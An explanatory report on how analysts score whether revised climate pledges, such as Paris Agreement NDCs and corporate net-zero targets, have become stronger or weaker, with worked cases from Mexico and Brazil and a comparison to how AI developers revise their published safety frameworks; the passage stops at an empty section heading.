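# Scoring whether climate pledges get stronger or weaker, and what this offers for judging AI safety commitments

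## What climate pledges, net-zero targets and AI safety frameworks are, and who scores them

Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in 2015, each country writes its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions and replaces it every five years. Many companies have promised to reach net-zero emissions by a set year, and some of them later move the year or narrow what the promise covers. Since 2023, a dozen developers of advanced AI models have published safety frameworks, which state what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The developers revise these frameworks too. In all three cases, whoever makes the commitment also writes and revises it, so someone outside has to judge whether each new version is stronger or weaker.

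Climate analysts have had much more practice at scoring commitments than anyone who studies AI companies. They have compared several rounds of pledges from most of the world's governments.

### Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

The treaty calls a country's pledge a nationally determined contribution, or NDC, and each government picks its own number. According to the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), countries must prepare a new pledge every five years and take account of the global stocktake, a collective review of progress that they first completed in 2023. Each pledge should also go further than the one before it, an expectation known as progression.

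Governments wrote their first pledges in 2015. According to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker*, they knew those pledges would not hold warming to 1.5°C and agreed to update them. By December 2021, 127 countries and the European Union had submitted new targets. Between 2022 and the UN climate conference in November 2024, 69 countries submitted an update.

Pledges for 2035 were due in 2025, and most governments were late. By the end of September 2025, UNFCCC had received 64, from countries that produced about 30% of global emissions in 2019. The number had reached 167 by 18 November 2026, according to a draft decision from this year's climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Climate Action Tracker considers the round over in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Because so many pledges came late, totals from autumn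 2025 and autumn 2026 cover different groups of countries. Governments can also leave the group, and the United States has now withdrawn from the Paris Agreement for the second time.

A pledge is usually a long document, with passages on finance, forests and adaptation to a warmer climate. Trackers focus mostly on the emissions target, which comes in several forms. An invented country that emitted 200 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2010 can illustrate these forms.

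The simplest form of climate pledge is an absolute cut from a base year, the past year against which the cut is measured. If a country emitted 200 million tonnes in 2010 and pledges to emit 40% less in 2035, it may emit 120 million tonnes in 2035.

Other pledges measure the cut from a business-as-usual baseline, a projection of emissions without new policy. Suppose the country's environment ministry projects 300 million tonnes for 2035. A 30% cut from that baseline allows 210 million tonnes, which is more than the country emitted in 2010. The strength of such a pledge depends on the forecast, which often comes from the same government that made the pledge.

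An intensity target limits emissions per unit of economic output. Say the country emitted half a kilogram for every dollar of output in 2010 and pledges to halve that figure by 2035. If its economy triples by then, it can emit 300 million tonnes and still meet the target.

Any of these targets can have a conditional part, which applies only if a condition is met, usually that foreign finance arrives. The country might promise to cut emissions 15% below the 2010 level by itself and 25% with help, which would allow 170 or 150 million tonnes respectively. In two estimates, the conditional parts add about three percentage points to the cut in global emissions by 2035. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports on a UN synthesis of 154 countries' pledges, published in October 2026, which put the cut at 6% without the conditional targets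 and 9% with them. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, used a smaller set of pledges a few months earlier and gives 8–9% and 11–12%.

Of the invented pledges, the 50% cut in intensity has the largest percentage but allows the most emissions. Headline percentages are therefore a poor guide to which of two pledges is stricter, or to whether a country has strengthened its pledge when the new version takes a different form.

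### Corporate net-zero targets

A net-zero target is a pledge to cut emissions by a stated year to a level that removals can balance. Removals take carbon dioxide out of the air, for example through new forests or machines that capture it. Many governments have such targets alongside their Paris pledges. Companies also set net-zero targets, but no treaty covers these, and they have no five-year cycle of updates.

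Corporate targets have an end year, commonly 2050, and the more serious ones also have an interim target, such as halving emissions by 2030. Outsiders can check the interim target soon, but most executives who announce a 2050 goal will have retired before anyone knows whether the company met it.

Coverage matters as much as the date. Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes", a scheme that comes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard:

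- Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, from its furnaces, boilers and vehicles.
- Scope 2 is what power stations and heating plants emit to produce the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else along the chain, from the suppliers' factories to the customers' use of the product.

Scope 3 accounts for nearly all of some companies' emissions. A hypothetical carmaker might emit 1 million tonnes from its plants and 1 million through the electricity it buys, while its suppliers and the cars it has sold account for another 48 million. A net-zero target for scopes 1 and 2 would cover 4% of those emissions. If the carmaker started with a target for all three scopes and later dropped scope 3, it could still advertise "net zero by 2050" after dropping almost all of its commitment. A company can make this change at any time unless a law or an outside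 standard prevents it.

### AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and a developer published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have joined them since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

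Most AI safety frameworks are built from if-then promises. The developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. These usually concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer tests its models against the thresholds, typically during training and before release, and promises to apply safeguards if a model reaches one. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, and others prevent users from accessing the dangerous ability. Many frameworks add that the developer will hold back a release, or stop developing the model, if the safeguards are not ready. Frameworks also set rules for who makes these decisions, who checks them and how the framework itself may change.

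OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a typical threshold, defined without numbers. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give meaningful help to novices (people with only a basic technical background) in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no number for that standard either. Unusually, Magic, a developer of coding models, set a numerical threshold. It promised to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark.

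The frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR's December 2025 comparison found deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks then public, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that frameworks vary in how often they call for tests and in how drastic the promised response is, from pausing development to deleting a model's weights.

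The twelve developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. There were still twelve in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of every framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed up in Seoul but had no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

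Developers revise these documents at will. Seven of the twelve have issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. The time between versions varies. Anthropic took thirteen months to replace its first version, according to the dates in METR's *Published company policies*, but has issued five versions in 2026 alone. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label, though most of these replacements made no substantive changes.

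Governments have begun to set some rules for how AI developers revise their safety frameworks. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

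California's law lets companies decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which developers are trusted to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. A developer that loosened a threshold and published its reasons on time would meet California's requirement for revisions. The European code specifies more of the content. For example, it requires risk tiers to be measurable.

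### The trackers

The UN climate secretariat adds pledges together and reports on them as a group. It does not grade individual countries, so others do that.

The Climate Action Tracker, run by the research organisations Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, is the scorer that most directly tracks whether climate pledges get stronger or weaker. It covers 40 countries that account for around 85% of global emissions, according to NewClimate Institute (2025), and assesses whether each new target is stronger than the last and whether it fits the 1.5°C goal. It lists other countries' pledges without analysing them.

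The UN Environment Programme publishes the Emissions Gap Report every year. The gap is the difference between where global emissions are heading under announced policies and pledges and where they would have to be to meet the temperature goals (Tandon and Keating, *UNEP*, 2025). The newest edition, published on 21 October 2026, calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). This is awkward for trackers, who have long used 1.5°C as their main benchmark.

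Climate Watch is a data platform of the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation based in Washington. Its NDC tracker records which countries have submitted new pledges (WRI, 2025).

The Net Zero Tracker covers net-zero targets. It is a joint project of Oxford Net Zero, the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, the Data-Driven EnviroLab and NewClimate Institute. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate more than 4,000 entities on whether their targets include the parts that make them credible, such as a plan and interim goals.

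The Science Based Targets initiative writes standards for corporate climate targets, and companies submit their targets and pay a fee to have them validated. The disclosure organisation CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and the conservation group WWF founded the initiative, which is now a separate charity.

These five sources are not fully independent of one another. NewClimate Institute is involved in two of them, and the World Resources Institute runs one and co-founded another. When the sources agree, it may be partly because they share people and methods.

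AI safety frameworks are now scored too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and concluded that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the current median. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies themselves. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five developers with fuller frameworks but says these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A smaller nonprofit, The Midas Project, logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits.

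Zhu observes that the research assessments all score a framework as it stood at one moment. A developer's score can therefore go out of date when the framework is next revised, and the score alone doesn't show whether the framework has become stronger or weaker. The Climate Action Tracker has for years compared each pledge with the one before it. Zhu's study is an early attempt to do the same for AI frameworks across developers.

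## Choosing the standard a new pledge must meet

A tracker needs a standard for judging whether a new pledge is good enough. The standard could require the new pledge to be no weaker than the old one, to be stronger, or to be the strongest the country could manage. A pledge can meet one of these standards and fail another, and the Paris Agreement offers some support for each.

### What the treaty requires

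Under Article 4.3 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each country's next pledge "will represent a progression beyond" its current one and "reflect its highest possible ambition". That ambition depends on the country's responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances, so a rich country should generally do more than a poor one. Article 4.11 lets a country change an existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

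Neither article specifies a unit of measurement. A government could measure progression by total emissions, emissions per unit of output or the number of sectors its pledge covers. The treaty doesn't set a starting point either, so each government picks its own base year or baseline and the data behind it.

Negotiators left these things open because they could not agree on who should control the pledges. Shmakova (2026) reports in *States’ Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* that, until the final days of the talks, some passages of the draft treaty left pledges entirely to each state, while others would have had governments approve each other's climate goals. The legal scholar Benoit Mayer (2024) adds in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard* that negotiators rejected a global emissions budget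 to divide among countries. A shared budget would have needed a common unit and common accounting. Negotiators also rejected a review of each pledge before it became final.

Governments have since agreed on some rules, such as not dropping a sector that an earlier pledge included. They have also discussed for more than a decade what features every pledge should have. The Oxford law professor Lavanya Rajamani notes in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that they still had not agreed in 2024 and postponed the matter until 2026.

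India's newest pledge shows how much freedom this leaves. According to *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, a University of Maryland analysis, India's 2035 pledge raises all three numerical targets from its 2030 pledge. That satisfies the wording of Article 4.3. But emissions per unit of output now have to fall only half as fast as before. If the economy grows at the same rate in both periods, total emissions may rise faster each year between 2030 and 2035 than the earlier pledge allowed between 2020 and 2030.

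For example, in a hypothetical economy growing 6% a year, cutting emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output) by 4% a year lets total emissions rise by about 2% a year. If a new pledge slows the cut to 2% a year, total emissions can rise by about 4% a year. The new pledge's end-year intensity target still looks stricter than the previous one, because intensity has kept falling.

### New pledges and updates

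Mayer (2023), in *Progression requirements applicable to state action on climate change mitigation*, separates two requirements. A new pledge must show active progression, while an update to an existing pledge need only avoid regression. Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement allows adjustments that raise ambition, and Mayer infers from this that governments may not ordinarily make adjustments that lower it.

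The difference matters most when a government repeats its old target. An update that changes nothing passes the non-regression test, but a new pledge at the old level fails the progression test. *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition* (2025), by Voigt, Sauter and other climate lawyers and scientists, also warns against confusing the two tests, because non-regression alone would let ambition stagnate.

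A scorer therefore has to know whether a document revises an existing pledge or is a successive pledge. Many governments that submitted a revised pledge around 2020 were changing a target they had already set for 2030. According to Voigt and colleagues, the duty to submit a successive pledge first applied to all countries in 2025. A tracker that marked down a 2020 update for repeating the old target arguably held it to a stricter standard than the treaty did.

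Even non-regression is hard to enforce. Mayer reviewed the first cycle of pledges and concluded that breaches of either requirement were "extremely difficult to demonstrate". Governments had often switched to a different type of target or changed the legal nature of the commitment. Others had changed the underlying data, as Brazil did for its base year.

Such changes are normal, but even an honest correction can loosen a pledge as much as a manipulated forecast can. In UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023), 84% of the governments with new or updated pledges had changed the basis of their targets, such as the reference point or the business-as-usual scenario. The secretariat considers that these changes improve the quality of pledges, and better data usually do improve it. But it also found that the changes significantly altered some countries' expected emissions in 2025 and 2030.

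### Effort and results

Mayer also finds that the requirements lack a clear definition, so better data would not settle everything. A scorer can judge the effort a government makes or the results it promises, and can consider national or global emissions. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel, its own emissions fall, but global emissions may not.

Effort and results do not always change together. Suppose a country has pledged to emit no more than 150 million tonnes in 2030. A recession then shuts several factories, and emissions drop to 140 million tonnes without any new policy. If the government now pledges 140 million, it promises a better result with no additional effort. Its neighbour might introduce a costly carbon tax just as natural gas prices rise and power companies go back to coal. That government would be making more effort but could not promise a better result.

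Mayer thinks "ambition" in Article 4.3 means effort. He reads the phrase "highest possible ambition" as a standard of due diligence, the legal term for a duty to take all reasonable steps towards a result without guaranteeing it. But nobody has a good measure of effort. Carbon prices don't measure it well, because few climate policies put a direct price on emissions and governments often have other reasons for taxing fuel. The same price is also a heavier burden in a poor country than in a rich one. Mayer concludes that assessors will usually have to use promised results instead, which he calls an imperfect proxy.

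Article 4.3 also asks for both "highest possible ambition" and "progression", which are hard to reconcile. If a country's last pledge was its highest possible ambition, it is unclear how the next one could go further, and if the next one can easily go further, the last one probably fell short. Mayer proposes judging "highest possible ambition" by effort and "progression" by accumulated results. A country that does its best every time should see its emissions fall steadily further below what they would otherwise have been, apart from setbacks such as a cold winter. He suggests measuring this over several years and against a business-as-usual scenario. That makes sense in theory, but such a scenario depends on the kind of forecasts that make some pledges so hard to compare.

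### Indicators of highest possible ambition

Voigt and colleagues are more optimistic about applying the standard. In their view, "highest possible ambition" determines how much further each pledge must go than the last. A government may not raise its target by 10% if 20% is within reach, or aim for net zero in 2050 if it could get there by 2040. They propose several indicators for judging whether a pledge meets the standard:

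- The size, foreseeability and urgency of the risk. Governments owe more care when the expected harm is greater. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, now finds severe risks at lower levels of warming than it did in its previous assessment, which makes the standard stricter. Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for doing less.
- A full assessment of the options for cutting emissions. It should cover all greenhouse gases and all sectors, and take account of falling costs. Solar panels, for example, have halved in price since 2015. It should also consider the IPCC's global pathways, in which emissions fall 43% below 2019 levels by 2030 and 60% by 2035. The government then has to give reasons why it could not set a higher target.
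- Credible enforcement at home. National laws or regulations should back the pledge, and an independent authority or the courts might oversee it.
- The timing of the cuts. A government should set out short-, medium- and long-term steps, and the more it postpones, the more it has to explain. Before writing a new pledge, it should also check the forecasts behind the old one. Renewable energy has grown faster than even the most optimistic predictions, so a target that once looked difficult may now be easy.

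These indicators apply to what a country can do by itself. Zambia's provisional 2025 pledge, for instance, promises a 25% cut by 2030 without help and 47% with substantial international support. Voigt and colleagues argue that the unconditional 25% must already reflect Zambia's highest possible ambition, with the conditional part coming on top.

Some indicators are much more useful to a scorer than others. The risk of climate change is a reason for every country to do more, so it does little to show which of two pledges from the same government is stronger. The assessment of options is more practical because outsiders can check whether a government published one and explained its choice, even if they don't know the most the country could do.

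Governments can make such explanations sound good, though. Almost all (98%) already include some information on progression and ambition with their pledges, but Voigt and colleagues say the variety of metrics limits objective assessment. Mayer reviewed governments' statements and found that none had difficulty concluding that its own pledge was as ambitious as possible.

People also disagree about what "possible" means. Switzerland's government added targets when it updated its pledge, but had to drop them after voters rejected them in a referendum. If political resistance counts as a limit on what is possible, any government can excuse a weak pledge by saying that the public would not accept a stronger one. But governments would be expected to override their voters under a standard that ignored resistance altogether. Mayer would give public acceptance a limited role at most.

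### The International Court of Justice's opinion

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts and governments take them seriously. The court said that a state's discretion over the content of its pledge "is limited", rejecting some states' argument that the content was entirely up to the country making it.

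The court reasoned that the word "will" in Article 4.3 is prescriptive, so progression and highest possible ambition are requirements. Progression means that a country's pledges "must become more demanding over time". The content of a pledge must also be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which the court took to be 1.5°C, so submitting a document on time is not enough. The court pointed out that governments must explain and account for their pledges, and that these duties would be meaningless if they could promise whatever they liked. It called the standard of care for preparing a pledge stringent, though what it requires varies with a country's past emissions, development and circumstances.

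The opinion strengthens the case for judging what a pledge contains, but the court did not supply a unit or baseline for scoring it. The court also acknowledged that Article 4.3 does not prescribe exactly what counts as progression.

Rajamani, who acted for Vanuatu in the proceedings, welcomes much of the opinion but finds the court's reading of "will" in Article 4.3 unconvincing. Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", the usual word for an obligation. Apart from Article 4.3, "will" appears only in predictions, for example that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. She thinks Article 4.3 creates a strong expectation but not an obligation.

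Rajamani also criticizes how the court arrived at 1.5°C. The court relied on decisions from two climate conferences, but both reaffirmed the treaty's full range, from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C. Governments did so again at their conference in Belém in November 2025, four months after the court's opinion. Before the opinion, Mayer had argued that nothing in the treaty's text requires a pledge to be consistent with the temperature goals. Trackers that grade pledges against 1.5°C can now cite the court, although the legal question remains disputed.

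Governments have been divided over the opinion. Shmakova reports that in 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting it, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. But at the Belém conference the Arab Group blocked attempts to mention the opinion in decisions on a fund for climate damage. National courts may make more use of it. Rajamani recounts that in January 2026 the Hague District Court cited the opinion in ruling the Netherlands' climate policy unlawful because it did not contribute fairly to the 1.5°C goal.

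No body under the Paris Agreement can apply the court's standards to a particular pledge. The global stocktake covers only collective progress. Technical experts review countries' reports but are not allowed to judge whether a pledge is adequate. A compliance committee took up the cases of 171 countries that missed the deadline for submitting pledges, but it cannot consider what those pledges contain. That leaves outside trackers and, occasionally, national courts to apply the standards.

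### Mexico's 2020 pledge in court

A court in Mexico had to decide whether the country's revised pledge was weaker than the original. Mexico had first pledged to cut its 2030 emissions to 22% below a business-as-usual baseline, or 36% with international support. Its December 2020 update kept both percentages. But the update raised the baseline and dropped the statement that emissions would peak in 2026, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico*.

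Greenpeace sued the president and several government bodies in March 2021 using an *amparo*, a Mexican procedure for challenging official acts that violate constitutional rights. According to Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of climate legislation and court cases, Greenpeace argued that the update broke the principle of non-regression in human rights law. It said that the higher baseline would allow an additional 14 million tonnes of emissions, and that the government had abandoned both the 2026 peak and a goal of halving emissions by 2050.

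A fairly small change in the forecast accounts for the 14 million tonnes. A country that pledges to stay 22% below its baseline may emit 78% of it, so each additional million tonnes in the baseline allows another 0.78 million tonnes of emissions. An increase of 14 million tonnes therefore implies that the baseline rose by about 18 million tonnes.

A judge ruled against Greenpeace in July 2021, and Greenpeace appealed. An appeal court, which had not been told of the ruling, was still considering whether to suspend Mexico's 2020 pledge for the duration of the case. On 21 September 2021 the court found the pledge regressive and suspended it, so the original 2015 commitments applied again.

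Climate Action Tracker used the old baseline to recalculate the unconditional target as 757 million tonnes in 2030, excluding forestry. The disputed 14 million tonnes were about 2% of that. The court had not ordered the government to write a more ambitious pledge, so Greenpeace had won back only the old target. Mexico submitted another update on 17 November 2022.

A month later, on 15 December, the same appeal court dismissed the case. It held that Greenpeace had not provided enough evidence that the 2020 pledge was regressive or that Mexico could emit 14 million tonnes more under it, according to Climate Change Laws of the World. The court did not find that the pledge was as strong as the original.

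The outcome fits Mayer's conclusion that breaches are hard to prove, even though this case was relatively simple because both versions had the same target year, percentages and type of target. It also shows how much the burden of proof matters. Voigt and colleagues would make the government show why it could not promise more, whereas the Mexican court expected the challenger to show that the government had promised less.

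### The evidence each standard needs

A scorer can apply "highest possible ambition" in two ways. The first is to estimate independently what the country could achieve. Mayer doubts this would convince a judge, because two experts with different assumptions can reach opposite conclusions. The second is to compare the pledge with what the government or its official advisers have said is possible.

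Mayer illustrates the second approach with an invented country, Carbonland. Its official climate committee recommends a carbon tax of 50 dollars a tonne in 2020, rising by 5 dollars every year. The government agrees, and its first pledge includes a tax of 75 dollars by 2025. Its next pledge raises the tax to only 80 dollars by 2030, although the committee's schedule would have reached 100 and the committee thinks the country could do even more. On a simple reading, the new pledge is a progression because the tax still rises, but it falls well short of what the country's own experts consider possible.

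Courts have used similar reasoning. In France, the Council of State ordered the government to take more measures because its policies would not meet its own statutory target. A weakness of this approach is that a government that has always understated what it can do will look consistent.

The table sets out what a scorer would need for each standard.

| Standard | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
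| Non-regression | Does the update allow more emissions than the version it replaces? | Both versions in tonnes, using the same data and accounting rules |
| Progression in results | Does the new pledge promise a better result than the old one? | The same figures, plus a measure of improvement and growth forecasts where the target depends on them |
| Progression in effort | Is the government doing more than before? | Its policies and their costs, and an estimate of emissions without them |
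| Highest possible ambition, judged independently | Could the country have promised more? | A study of its options, and a decision about which obstacles count |
| Highest possible ambition, judged by the country's own statements | Does the pledge match what officials or their advisers called possible? | Official studies, earlier strategies and the reasons given for the target |
| Adequate contribution to 1.5°C | Is the country doing enough towards the global goal? | A global emissions path and a rule for sharing the cuts among countries |

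Non-regression is a sensible first test because it needs the least evidence and the fewest value judgments. It would detect a higher baseline like Mexico's, but a government could pass it forever by repeating the same target. Stricter standards can detect this stagnation, but they require more assumptions, which a government can dispute. A tracker can publish those assumptions and call a result uncertain, while a court has to rule for one side. Under any of these standards, anyone comparing promised emissions must first convert both versions of the pledge into tonnes on the same basis.

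## Restating the old and new pledge in the same terms

To compare two versions of a pledge, a scorer works out how much each one allows the country to emit in the same year, counting the same gases and sectors and using the same emissions data. For a percentage cut from a base year, the formula is:

allowed emissions = base-year emissions × (1 − percentage cut)

With a business-as-usual baseline, the projection replaces the base-year figure, and an intensity target also needs a growth forecast.

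Governments mostly advertise the percentage, but the base-year figure matters just as much. It comes from the national inventory, the official estimate of a country's emissions, which researchers revise every few years. If a revision raises the base-year figure, a government can keep the same percentage and still end up with a weaker pledge, as Brazil did in 2020.

### Brazil's 2030 pledge in four versions

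In September 2015, Brazil pledged to cut its net emissions (emissions minus the carbon that growing forests and other land absorb) to 37% below the 2005 level by 2025. It added an "indicative" target of 43% by 2030. It revised the pledge in 2020, 2022 and 2023. *Brazil's NDC* (2023), from the Brazilian climate policy institute Talanoa, calculates the net emissions each version allowed, in billions of tonnes.

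| Version | 2005 emissions | Cut by 2030 | Allowed in 2030 | Allowed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53.1% (from a fixed ceiling) | 1.20 | 1.32 |

The headline percentage for 2030 never fell, but the emissions ceiling rose by about a third in 2020 and by 2023 had only returned to its original level.

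A scorer can separate the effects of new data from those of the government's decisions. In 2020 the percentage stayed the same, so the whole 0.42 billion tonne increase in the ceiling came from the higher base-year figure. In 2022 both numbers changed. If Brazil had kept its 43% cut, the newer inventory alone would have lowered the ceiling from 1.62 to 1.46 billion tonnes. Raising the cut to 50% lowered it by another 0.18 billion. The split is slightly different if the scorer changes the percentage first. In 2023 the data stayed the same, so the final reduction of 0.08 billion tonnes came entirely from the government's decision.

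The 2022 update was therefore stronger than the 2020 version, but only about half of the improvement came from a higher target. The update was still weaker than the original pledge. Instituto Talanoa's *Brazil's updated NDC fails to improve climate ambition* (2022) put the difference at 81 million tonnes for 2030 and 314 million tonnes for 2025, where the government had left the cut at 37%.

Climate Action Tracker's totals are lower because they exclude forests and other land use, but they follow the same pattern. Its *Brazil* (2024) gives 890 million tonnes for the first version, then 1,299, 962 and 884 million for the next three. The small gap between the first and last figures comes only from the tracker's conversion method.

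Climate Action Tracker's *Climate Target Update Tracker* labelled Brazil's 2020 update "Did not increase ambition", although its analysis said the update "effectively weakens" both targets. The new ceilings were well above what the tracker expected Brazil to emit under its existing policies. The tracker found the 2022 update still weaker than the original. An early note in Climate Action Tracker's *Brazil* also classed the 2023 version as "did not increase ambition", so the same label covered a version that raised the ceiling by a third and one that brought it back down. Readers have to check the analysis to learn whether a country has repeated its pledge or weakened it.

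The calculation in tonnes also leaves out some of what Brazil removed. The original pledge listed measures for reaching the target, including ending illegal deforestation in the Amazon by 2030 and restoring 12 million hectares of forest, but the 2020 text mentioned neither.

### When new data weakens a pledge

Brazil had good reasons to revise its inventory. La Rovere, Prolo and Borges (2021) explain in *Scientific and legal analysis of the new Brazilian nationally determined contribution (NDC)* that satellites show how much forest disappears each year but not how much carbon it contained. Researchers estimate the carbon from aerial surveys, some of them very old, and from ground surveys that cover only a small part of the country. New estimates for land use account for most of the increase in the 2005 figure.

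Observatório do Clima, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, called Brazil's update a "trick maneuver." It agreed that national targets should always use the latest inventory, but objected that Brazil had left its percentage cut unchanged. Its *NDC and the carbon trick maneuver* (2020) argues that Brazil should have raised the cut to 57% to keep the emissions ceiling it had indicated in 2015.

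The government has a case, though, because the target was a percentage and the first pledge gave the tonnes only in an attachment "for clarification purposes". If a scorer applies the newer inventory to both versions, each allows 1.62 billion tonnes. So besides using the same data for both versions, the scorer has to decide whether the government had promised a percentage or an amount.

The answer depends on how the new data affects the target year. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, 60 million from clearing forest and 40 million from everything else. It pledges a 50% cut and plans to meet it by clearing less forest, which would reduce emissions from clearing to 10 million tonnes. Then a survey finds that the forests hold 50% more carbon than scientists had thought.

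Base-year emissions are now 90 + 40 = 130 million tonnes. The original plan would lead to 15 + 40 = 55 million in the target year. If the government keeps its 50% cut, it may emit 65 million and could clear more forest than planned. If it keeps the old ceiling of 50 million, it has to do slightly more than before. To promise the same effort, it would need a cut of about 58%. Keeping the 50% cut would have required the same effort only if the new data had raised emissions by the same proportion in both years.

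Brazil probably resembles this example. In its original pledge, Brazil foresaw an end to illegal deforestation in the Amazon by 2030, so correcting the estimate of carbon in cleared forest should add a lot to the 2005 figure and much less to the 2030 figure. Climate Action Tracker made a similar argument when it said that only the estimates of past emissions had changed. That is slightly overstated, because some clearing would have continued and the correction would apply to it too. But it is hard to see how the correction could justify another 0.42 billion tonnes in 2030.

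A scorer can check this in the inventory. La Rovere and colleagues note that good statistical practice is to recalculate the estimates for all years when the method changes, so the new edition should show whether the recent estimates rose as much as the base-year estimate.

The two ceilings can also be compared with recent emissions. Observatório do Clima estimated Brazil's net emissions in 2019 at 1.57 billion tonnes. The ceiling pledged in 2020 therefore required almost no reduction by 2030, whereas the original ceiling would have required a cut of nearly a quarter.

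In its 2020 text, *Brazil's Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)*, the Brazilian government argued that its pledge had become more ambitious. It pointed out that a 43% cut by 2030 is larger than a 37% cut by 2025, and that the 2030 target had become an official commitment. La Rovere and colleagues reply that progression has to be material and not just nominal. The 2025 target also weakens the government's argument, because it had been a firm commitment from the beginning and its ceiling still rose by almost half a billion tonnes.

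The 2020 text also allowed the base-year figure to change again whenever inventory methods improved. Brazil submitted its next inventory a month later, in January 2021, and the new figure for 2005 was lower. This arguably made the pledge stricter, though no one had decided to tighten it.

A scorer should treat data changes in both directions alike. If the government keeps the same percentage but new data lets it emit more than its original plan allowed, the pledge has become weaker, whatever the government's motives. If new data makes the same plan look like a larger cut, the government deserves no credit for extra effort. Instituto Talanoa's *Brazilian NDC with corrected targets for 2025 and 2030* (2023) applied this reasoning to Brazil's 53.1% cut, which it attributed to the newer inventory and not to greater effort. The same issue arises when a government revises a forecast, as Mexico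 did before Greenpeace took it to court.

### Fixed ceilings

In 2023 Brazil set its target in tonnes, promising to emit no more than 1.20 billion in 2030 and giving the percentage cut only for comparison. If a later inventory raised the 2005 figure to 3 billion tonnes, the ceiling would stay at 1.20 billion and the cut would become 60%. Under the 2022 pledge, the same revision would have raised the ceiling from 1.28 to 1.5 billion tonnes.

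Talanoa had been recommending such a mechanism since 2020, according to Política por Inteiro's *Brazil sets absolute emissions targets in revised NDC* (2023). Climate Action Tracker also considered the new wording an improvement, although the target was no more ambitious than the original.

A fixed ceiling removes the base-year problem, but new data can still change the estimate of what a country emits in the target year, which makes the ceiling easier or harder to meet. And if the ceiling applies to net emissions, how much factories, farms and vehicles may emit depends on how much carbon the forests absorb or release.

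This made a large difference to Brazil's rating. In 2024 Climate Action Tracker calculated that the ceiling left 884 million tonnes for everything except land use, which implies it expected land use to emit about 300 million. Brazil then published a national climate plan in which forests and other land absorb 75 million tonnes more than they emit in 2030. The rest of the economy could therefore emit 1,275 million tonnes under the same ceiling. Although the government had not changed the 2030 target, Climate Action Tracker downgraded it from "Almost sufficient" to "Insufficient" on its measure of a fair contribution, and to "Highly insufficient" against its modelled path for cuts within Brazil.

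The tracker explains the recalculation, but its comparison table still lists the first pledge at 890 million tonnes and the 2023 version at 1,275 million. A reader who saw only the table would think Brazil had loosened its target by more than 40%, although both versions set the same net ceiling. To make the figures comparable, the tracker would have to apply the new forest assumption to the first pledge too.

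Brazil's pledge for 2035 returns to a percentage, a cut of 59–67% from 2005 levels. It also gives the equivalent in tonnes, 0.85–1.05 billion, but the tracker describes those amounts as indicative. If a new inventory changes the 2005 figure, Brazil could face the same dispute again.

### China's and the European Union's 2035 pledges

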